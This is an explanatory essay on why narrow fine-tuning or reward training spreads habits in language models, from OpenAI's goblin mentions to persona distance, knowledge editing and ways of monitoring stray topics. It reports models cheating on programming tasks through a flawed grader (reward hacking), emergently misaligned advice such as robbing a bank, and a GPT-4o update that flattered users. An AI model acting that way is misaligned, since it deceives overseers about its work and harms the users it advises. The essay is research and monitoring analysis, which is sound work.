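Some readers suspected a more specific source, Willison's (2025) post *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, which nicknamed GPT-5 "my Research Goblin". The post appeared on 6 September 2025, more than five months after the first goblin in Ace Linguist's chats, so it cannot have started the habit, though it may have added to the mentions of goblins online.

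Online writing and the Nerdy reward are therefore compatible explanations, since online writing could explain why the word was available and the reward explains why it became so much more common.

To explain why it was goblins in particular, a participant in the thread started by pants2 suggested that such metaphors are efficient, because engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" and one word conveys hidden, unpredictable trouble. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Another possibility is that "goblin" was already more common than similar words before this training. Suppose that "goblin" starts out in one answer in 10,000 and "kobold" in one in a million, and that the reward favours both equally. After the 40 rounds of training in the earlier example, goblins appear in 13% of answers and kobolds in about 0.15%. It would look as if training had favoured goblins, even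 though the two words differed only in how often they appeared at the start.

Before OpenAI published its account, outsiders had proposed different causes. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several, including a theory that goblins were a safe way for the model to reason about cheating on its rewards. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's account confirms the exaggeration but does not mention human raters or explain how the Nerdy reward came to score mentions of creatures higher.

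The same post describes a small experiment in which its author asked five GPT models for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word and a topic for a chat about fantasy, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" to the first two questions and did not mention goblins in response to the third. The author concluded that the evidence went against a training artefact, but OpenAI's explanation later showed that the goblins were one. The questions were part of the problem, because the habit was to use goblins as metaphors for other things, and a question about creatures gives a model no reason to do that. Ten attempts are also very few, since a habit that shows up in 5% of answers would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

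A researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News (2026) connected the episode with the demand for better models at an ever faster pace, and expected more such faults to slip through. OpenAI's account offers little support for this connection. It describes a reward with an unnoticed side effect, and does not suggest that more time would have exposed the side effect before release. The closest it comes to supporting the connection is that OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of GPT-5.4's goblins.

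### Weddings and other products of a reward

An older case at OpenAI was far more extreme. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post, recounts it from Paul Christiano, who had worked there. His team had trained a GPT model to write text that a second model would score as positive in sentiment, and had accidentally trained it for too long. The model's text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The text usually reached the wedding by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

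This is a second-hand anecdote with no published data, and the team tried only prompts from a collection of fiction. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Still, the mechanism is easy to understand. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward high scores but also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

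$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text that follows and $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for that text. The reward is $r(y)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reward in the wedding case depended only on the text $y$. A happy text got a high score even if it had nothing to do with the prompt, so the same kind of text scored highest for every prompt. If the sentiment model scored weddings above all other happy events, enough training would lead every story to a wedding. The factor $\pi_0$ would explain why the stories get there by reasonable steps, because the original model gives a smooth transition a higher probability than an abrupt one. This factor has less influence as $\beta$ shrinks.

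OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward under a single prompt and alongside other rewards, so the reward itself did not favour goblins in ordinary answers. The wedding model's reward, by contrast, applied everywhere from the start, so the behaviour did not have to transfer from one setting to another.

Overtraining against a reward produces stock wording more often than a stock subject. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also reproduces summaries from an OpenAI model that the company had deliberately overtrained against a model of human preferences. The summaries follow one template, down to recurring misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". Lambert's lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback list similar symptoms in early chat models, including the phrase "As an AI language model" and the word "JavaScript" repeated over and over.

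The evidence is less clear for words overused in scientific writing, of which "delve" is the best known. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 such words by tracking trends in published abstracts and comparing human abstracts with ones written by GPT-3.5. The comparison made it plausible that training on human preferences contributed to the overuse, but a small study with human readers did not settle the cause.

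People can be too quick to blame a reward when a model keeps repeating itself. *Mysteries of mode collapse* is mostly about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that kept giving the same answers and often chose 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. The author had spent months attributing this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and dozens of people had heard the explanation without objecting. According to a correction now at the top of the post, several credible sources said OpenAI had not trained the model with that method.

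## Why a narrow change to a model's weights spreads

OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward under a single system prompt, but goblins also became more common in answers written without that prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning does not prevent this spread. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the desired answers under the training prompt, and the model then uses the same weights under every other prompt.

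In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the developer looks for weights $W$ that minimise

$$L(W) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log P_W(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\right]$$

Here $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the training prompt, $x$ is a user's request, $y$ is the example answer to it, and $P_W$ is the probability the model gives that answer. The loss $L$ falls as the example answers become more probable. No other prompt appears in the formula, so a model that mentions goblins only under $s_{\text{tr}}$ can have the same loss as one that mentions them everywhere.

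The amount that prompts share inside the model determines which of these two models results. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin under prompt $s$ are $c + p_s$, where $c$ is common to all prompts and $p_s$ is specific to $s$. Both terms affect the sum equally, so gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, raises them equally. If training on one prompt raises its log-odds by 8, then $c$ rises by 4, which raises the log-odds under every other prompt by 4. If goblins initially appeared in one in 10,000 answers under every prompt, they would then appear in 23% of answers under the training prompt and 0.5% under any other.

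A real model's answers to different questions depend on overlapping sets of weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. It compared the direction in which the first step of training would move the weights with the direction that would make malicious answers to unrelated questions more likely. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.02 for steps based on real text and 0.000003 for a random step. Ordinary chat overlapped slightly more than insecure code did, so most of the overlap doesn't come from bad content. Training on almost any text seems to change the answers to unrelated questions a little.

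*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

### Distance from the default persona

Some trained habits nevertheless appear only under the prompt used in training. To explain why, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the character it shows when the prompt assigns no role, still influences the model when the prompt does assign one. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect every role, while training that changes only one role should not spread to the others.

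A preliminary experiment showed that default behaviour can survive an instruction against it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. They then added a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests. It still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none.

The main experiment used 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B), 15 system prompts and four behaviours. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the visible tests. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", roles such as an angel, a merchant and a homunculus, and a string of random text.

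The goblin examples paired ordinary requests with answers written by Qwen3-4B, which was instructed to include a goblin in every answer. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and the answer refers to "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". All the goblin models were trained on the same answers, so for a given base model only the system prompt differed.

Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be the share of answers that show the behaviour when a model trained under $s_{\text{tr}}$ runs under prompt $s$. The narrowness of the training is

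$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

where $S$ contains the other test prompts, apart from any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 5% on average elsewhere, its narrowness is 55 percentage points. A value near zero usually means that the behaviour has spread everywhere. But a model that never learned the behaviour also scores zero, so the rate under the training prompt matters too.

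Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token to get one vector per prompt. The distance is 1 minus the cosine between that vector and the default prompt's vector, averaged over a band of middle layers.

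Habits trained under prompts far from the default persona tended to stay narrow. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squared, these correlations suggest that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to forecast how far a particular habit will spread.

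They also used activation patching to look for the part of the text each habit depended on. While a fine-tuned model processed a request, they replaced some of its activations at one layer with the original model's activations for the same input. If the behaviour then became rarer, the replaced activations had contributed to it. They patched activations for either the part of the input containing the system prompt or a short marker that opens the model's answer and is the same in every conversation.

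When a model's mentions of goblins had stayed confined to its training prompt, patching the system prompt made them much rarer and patching the marker did little. The model trained as a "helpful assistant", whose mentions of goblins had spread widely, showed the opposite pattern. This makes sense because a habit that depends on a marker found in every conversation can appear in every conversation. Cheating on programming tasks followed the same trend, although patching a single layer often removed only part of the habit. In one model, it reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

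### How earlier training affects later training

Zhao and colleagues also trained models in two stages to test whether closeness to the default persona causes habits to spread, since a correlation can't establish this. They taught each model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained it on goblins again under a role prompt. The first stage reduced the narrowness of the second from 63.5 to 4.8 points, averaged over three role prompts.

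| Goblin training | Mentions under the role prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Role prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then role prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of that fall is unsurprising, because training under the default prompt had already put goblins in nearly half of all answers. The increase from role training is better evidence. Role training alone left mentions under other prompts at 0.4%, but it raised them by more than 20 points when it followed the default-prompt training. The effect also carried over between behaviours. Flattery trained under a role prompt had a narrowness of 20.7 points, which fell to 7.4 if the model had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt.

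In another experiment, the researchers moved a role closer to the default persona without teaching it any of the four behaviours. Under a prompt describing a playful mentor, they trained the model to respond to 8,000 pieces of web text as it would with no system prompt. This cut the prompt's distance from the default by 94%. When they later trained cheating under the same prompt, the narrowness of the cheating was -0.1 instead of 18.5, meaning it had spread completely. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6.

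Narrowness fell much less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3. This suggests that distance is not the only factor, because goblins would otherwise have spread almost everywhere too. A control suggests that some of the effect on flattery came from additional training of any kind. Teaching one unrelated role to imitate another barely changed the mentor prompt's distance from the default, but the narrowness of flattery fell to 16.9.

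### How well this explains OpenAI's goblins

The playful-mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When a small model was trained to mention goblins under that sentence, the mentions mostly stayed in answers given under it, so the prompt alone does not reproduce the leak into ordinary answers in a small model. The narrow effect at 61.9 therefore fits the theory poorly.

The mismatch is smaller than it appears because narrowness is measured in percentage points, while OpenAI reported a relative rise. While the Nerdy setting was available, its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The small models trained only under a role prompt mentioned goblins about 160 times as often under that prompt as elsewhere. In both cases, models that often mentioned goblins under one prompt also mentioned them occasionally elsewhere. Whether 0.4%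 was a large relative rise depends on how often the original model mentioned goblins.

GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because its goblins increased even without a Nerdy setting. The two-stage results suggest two possible missing steps, although both are inferences that nobody has tested on OpenAI's models:

- Earlier training may have given the default persona a slight goblin habit, which made the later Nerdy training spread further. The goblins and gremlins in Ace Linguist's chats from before GPT-5.1 are consistent with this.
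- OpenAI may have reused Nerdy rollouts as training examples without the Nerdy prompt attached. That would amount to training on goblins under the default prompt, which was enough by itself to spread them in the small model.

The laboratory version also differs from OpenAI's case in ways that could matter. Its models have 4 and 8 billion weights, and they were trained by supervised learning on examples that all contained a goblin. OpenAI's goblins began as an occasional word in answers that reinforcement learning happened to reward.

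### Keeping the default persona unchanged

If habits spread through the default persona, then preventing that persona from changing should contain them. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(W) = L_{\text{task}}(W) + \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\big\|\,P_W(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

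$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss under the training prompt, $P_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $s_\emptyset$ is the default prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The penalty therefore grows as the model's answers under the default prompt move away from $P_0$'s. A simpler version, called replay, has the original model write answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

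The researchers tested both versions on goblins trained under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which the habit normally spreads widely:

| Model | Method | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 50.5% |
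| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The penalty is defined only on the default prompt, but it also protected prompts not used in training, such as one for a world-weary detective. This is some of the best evidence for the theory. It also means the method limits where a habit appears instead of removing it, so a company using it this way would still have had mentions of goblins in its Nerdy setting.

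A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning had a stronger effect. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that let the model supply its own test and pass automatically. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating never exceeded 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the penalty made cheating so rare during training that the reward had few chances to reinforce it.

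They did not test this version on goblins, and the comparison may not hold. The original model never cheated in their tests, whereas OpenAI's models probably mentioned goblins occasionally before the Nerdy training began. The penalty pulls a model towards its starting point, so it would preserve any existing tendency to mention goblins.

### A word learned from one text

A habit can also start from a single piece of text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught language models strange passages one at a time, repeating each over 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. After learning a passage in which people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as "vermilion".

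The researchers call this priming. For a keyword $w$ and a set of unfinished sentences $q_j$ on the same general theme, such as colours, they define the priming score as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid q_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid q_j)}\right]$$

Researchers repeated the experiment with 1,320 passages built around 12 keywords. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its passage before training. Keywords with a probability above about one in a thousand caused very little priming, while less likely ones caused more.

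This may help explain why goblins appear unprompted, since "goblin" is normally an unlikely word in an explanation of a software bug. But priming was much weaker when the test sentences came from a different theme, so learning about vermilion had little effect on sentences about jobs or countries. The score can also make a small effect look large. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 scores 100 and still hardly ever appears.

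Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50% to 95% with two methods, while the models still learned the passages. One rewrites the training text, and the other discards the largest changes to the weights. The second method's success is surprising because one might expect the largest changes to carry most of the new information.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise than ordinary training, altering one fact and leaving everything else alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a widely used method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME can, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

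ROME treats one matrix of weights in a middle layer, here called $A$, as a lookup table that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $Ak$. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject. The software runs the model on short random passages that end with "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of the name.
2. Find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalises changes to the model's general description of the Space Needle.
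3. Change the matrix so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$, while disturbing other entries as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$A' = A + \frac{(v_* - Ak_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. Applying the new matrix to any key $k$ gives the side effect of the edit:

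$$A'k - Ak = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Ak_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key, $k_*$, and close to 0 for a key that barely resembles it. So the edit shifts the output for every key in the same direction, towards Paris, by an amount that depends only on how much the key resembles $k_*$. A question about the Space Needle's height contains the same name and produces nearly the same key, so the output shifts by almost the full amount.

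Meng and colleagues found that ROME was specific, in the sense that edits rarely changed answers about other subjects. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, added tests in which the edited subject was present. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, one fact at a time, using 1,683 facts. In their running example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. The table shows how often the model considered the correct answer more probable than the edited one:

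| What the model has to complete | Example | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same property of another subject | The Louvre Museum is located in | 82% | About 80% |
| Another property of the edited subject | The color of Eiffel Tower is | 80% | 12% |
| The same property of another subject, after the edited sentence | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | 62% | 30% |

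The first row resembles the original test and shows almost no damage. In the second row, the edited answer had an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%, so the model tended to give "New York" as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. In the third row, the probabilities were 24.9% for the edited answer and 10.5% for the correct one. Larger models had the same problem. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the score for other properties of the edited subject fell from 84% to 15%.

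Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's attention mechanism. After an edit, some parts of the model put far too much attention weight on the edited name and too little on the rest of the question. To test this, the researchers replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the original model's. The probability of the edited answer fell by 54% in one type of test and by 90% in the other. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention directly and saw the answer's probability change.

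*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to an earlier step, where ROME acts at the last token of the subject's name. In a sentence such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the model processes the footballer's name before it reaches the words that specify the property. An edit at the name that changes his citizenship to British can therefore also affect the model's answers about his wife.

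The two explanations are compatible. The edit changes how the model represents the name regardless of the question, and excessive attention then lets that change dominate the answer. Both groups built improved methods, but the problem remained. Limiting attention raised GPT-J's score for other properties from 12% to 28%, still far below the original 80%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a false fact can make a model wrong about other facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four recent open models on substitutions such as making Lyon the capital of France. They then retested facts that the models had previously answered correctly and that lay up to five links away in a network of related facts. The models now answered about 36% of roughly 139,000 checks incorrectly. Facts whose answers also appeared in many other facts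 were the most vulnerable. The test counted wrong answers of every kind, so it shows that errors spread, but those errors need not have involved the substituted answers, such as Lyon.

These edits resemble topic intrusion on a small scale, because a fixed answer repeatedly appears where it doesn't belong. But the ROME failures occur only when the edited name is somewhere in the text, so there is no reason to expect an edit about the Eiffel Tower to put New York in an answer about soup.

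### When a disposition spreads

Training can also spread a disposition, a general way of behaving, without spreading any particular subject. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, which Nadaf summarises, training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, 20% of the time on a selected set of eight and 6% on a larger set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the intentions behind it.

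In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. A reward is only a number, with no malicious text to copy, so they inferred that the training had strengthened a character the model could already represent. Steering experiments support this inference, since turning up a "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

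Training on harmless examples can also produce misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "weird generalization", in which a model learns facts that are individually innocuous but together imply a particular persona.

Tying the training to an unusual prompt does little to confine the resulting disposition to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under a system prompt that contained only a made-up session number. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that number and 48.8% under other prompts. Their penalty reduced the rate under other prompts to 3.3%.

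Gentler training doesn't solve the problem either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. Under many different training settings, the two rates followed approximately the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

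Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, $p_{\text{other}}$ is the rate on another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With the invented values $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 21% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the home repair rate would be 49%.

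Changing the learning rate, the length of training or other common settings mostly moved a model along its line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening the intended behaviour. Training only the later layers worked better for unsafe advice. When a model was trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, $\beta$ was 0.37 if training changed only the last three layers and 0.63 if it changed only the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Nobody has checked whether mentions of a subject such as goblins follow such a line.

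Susceptibility also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. Qwen's score may be low partly because the light form of fine-tuning they used reached only part of that model's unusual architecture.

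### Where the comparison with topic intrusion fails

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but these effects usually differ from topic intrusion. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, which has nothing to do with cars. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as misaligned behaviour whose content falls outside the training subject, so a model would not qualify just because it kept bringing up cars.

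Research on emergent misalignment can overlook topic intrusion even when it occurs. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o trained on insecure code tended to generate code, which their grader did not count as misaligned. That choice is reasonable in a study of malicious behaviour, but the stray code would be the main result in a study of topic intrusion.

Character and subject also seem to occupy mostly different parts of a model's activations. Nadaf found a small set of directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one across four unrelated subjects. About 90% of this set lay outside the corresponding set for topics. Removing the character directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also removed the behaviour the training was supposed to teach. The study covers a single model, and its results are no reason to expect that the same intervention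 would stop a model from mentioning a subject.

The goblin case may fall between the two, since it is unclear whether the Nerdy reward favoured the playful style or the creature words. Research on dispositions applies fairly directly if it favoured the style, but priming is the closer comparison if it favoured the words. OpenAI could tell which it was by checking whether answers without the Nerdy prompt also became more playful in other ways as goblin mentions became more common.

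## Monitoring how often a known topic appears

Once a company knows which subject to watch for, it can measure how often its models raise that subject and look for an increase. Ordinary tests don't measure this, because they mostly check whether an answer is correct or harmful. Grok's reply about Gunnar Henderson would have passed a test of baseball knowledge if the statistics were right, regardless of what it went on to say about South Africa. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric and can be traced to a specific change.

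Tests can miss even an obvious fault. In late August 2025, a configuration error made some Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this fault and two others. The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes a Thai greeting in the middle of a calculation but still gets the right result will pass a test that marks only the result.

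### How a flattering model passed its tests

The closest documented parallel is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI realised by that Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through:

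- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

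The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the changes in the update was a new training reward based on the same ratings. If training teaches a model to please raters in an undesirable way, their ratings will not reveal the problem.

These tests could miss mentions of goblins for reasons similar to why they missed flattery, though flattery isn't topic intrusion. Mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer wrong, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" can be charming. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add flattery to its release tests and let behaviour problems block a launch. But a flattery test doesn't measure how often a model mentions goblins, so GPT-5.1 still launched about six months later with more of them than before.

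### Canary prompts

The easiest way to check for a stray topic is to ask questions that give the model no reason to mention it. An engineer might write 20 of these canary prompts, including one about HBO's name changes, and have software send them to the model before and after every change to the system. The software then searches the answers for listed topics, such as South Africa or goblins.

If a fault puts the subject into a share $u$ of unrelated replies, the chance that $n$ canary prompts all miss it is

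$$(1-u)^n$$

With $u = 30\%$ and $n = 20$, this is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. Twenty questions would almost certainly catch a fault of this size if they are as likely to trigger it as users' questions are.

The test prompts have to take the same route through the system as users' messages. Questions sent straight to the model would have missed Grok's fault of July 2025, which came from code upstream of the bot. The software should also send the prompts on a schedule, because a test that ran only after approved changes would have missed the change to Grok's prompt in May, which bypassed review. An hourly test might have detected that change before 5 a.m. Pacific time, several hours before users noticed, without depending on the monitoring team that xAI later promised.

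Outsiders can run scheduled tests too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers requested a single token each time and recorded the probabilities the model assigned. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. This method is sensitive and cheap, but it shows only that something changed. Someone would still have to read full answers to learn whether the change had introduced a stray subject.

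Canary prompts are nearly useless for monitoring a rare habit. If a word appears in 0.055% of responses, 20 prompts will miss it about 99% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 5,400 prompts, and one sighting would not show that the word had become more common.

### Counting words in live traffic

To detect a small rise, a company has to compare large numbers of responses from the old and new versions. Suppose that a word appears in 0.02% of the old version's responses and 0.055% of the new version's. The starting rate is invented, but the increase is the 175% that OpenAI measured for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately

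$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the false-alarm rate the company will tolerate, and $z_\beta$ depends on the chance it wants of detecting a real rise. A one-sided false-alarm rate of 0.001 gives $z_\alpha = 3.09$, and an 80% chance of detection (80% power) gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. With these values, the formula gives about 95,000 responses from each version. The word would appear about 19 times in the responses from before the change and 52 times in those from after it.

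A company could also track 50,000 words at once in case one of them starts appearing more often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per word, each comparison would produce about 50 false alarms. To limit the risk of any false alarm to 5%, the company can divide that risk among all the words, which gives a threshold of one in a million per word. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 4.75 and the sample to about 190,000 responses, twice as many as tracking one word requires.

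Both figures depend on responses being independent, which they rarely are within a conversation. The three goblins that pants2 found in a single chat are weaker evidence than three from separate chats. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty by conversation. A simpler solution is to sample one response from each conversation.

The two sets of responses also have to come from similar requests. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its fiction and 0.01% of everything else. If fiction grows from 2% to 6% of requests, the overall rate rises from about 0.03% to 0.07%, even though the model has not changed. Comparing fiction with fiction and coding with coding avoids this problem. The comparison should also match languages, partly because, as Wu and colleagues note, English lists of overused words transfer poorly to Chinese.

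Each response needs a timestamp as well as a model name, because two versions of a model can share a name. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced one of its models without changing the name developers use to call it. Sorting responses by that name alone would have mixed the two versions together.

### Legitimate mentions and news events

A company can separate stray mentions from legitimate ones with a relevance judge, usually another language model, which is given the request and the answer and labels whether the request gave any reason to raise the subject. The company only needs to run the judge on answers that contain the word, which keeps the cost down. It can then estimate the rate of unwarranted mentions from the judge's labels.

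The judge will make mistakes, and these matter most when legitimate mentions surge. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day, and suppose that the judge catches 90% of stray mentions of South Africa but also wrongly flags 5% of proper ones:

| Day | Stray mentions | Proper mentions | Answers flagged | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 98 | About 7 | 0.02% | 0.07% |
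| Election | 4 | 396 | About 23 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Faulty prompt | 152 | 98 | About 142 | 1.52% | 1.42% |

The fault is still easy to see, but the measured rate more than triples on election day, mostly because the judge has four times as many appropriate mentions to misclassify. These errors could easily hide a smaller fault.

OpenAI's automated graders have produced false alarms of this kind. GPT-5.5 appeared to produce more hateful content than GPT-5.4 in one test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the difference to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A relevance judge could make the same mistake with a request to translate a story about goblins.

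The judge can also change, for instance when its developer updates the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have labelled and having the current judge score them again at regular intervals. Because the answers and labels stay the same, the judge must have changed if it starts to disagree with the labels more often. The same design uses a cheap judge on every answer and a more expensive one on a sample.

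The best way to avoid mistaking the effect of news for a fault in a new version is to run the old and new versions at the same time. During a gradual release, some users get the new version while others still have the old one. An election raises mentions of South Africa in both groups, while a fault in the new version raises them only among its users. Comparing this week with last week lacks this control. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as lying about the use of tools. For a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under the same model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

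### An alarm rule for repeated checks

A company that checks new data every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per comparison, it can expect about nine false alarms a year even if nothing goes wrong. Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes a similar problem, because each test is another chance for the result to cross the threshold by luck.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a rule that remains valid however often anyone checks. It measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the model's behaviour has changed. The gambler starts with $W_0 = 1$, and each new batch of answers multiplies the wealth by a score $S_t$:

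$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,S_t$$

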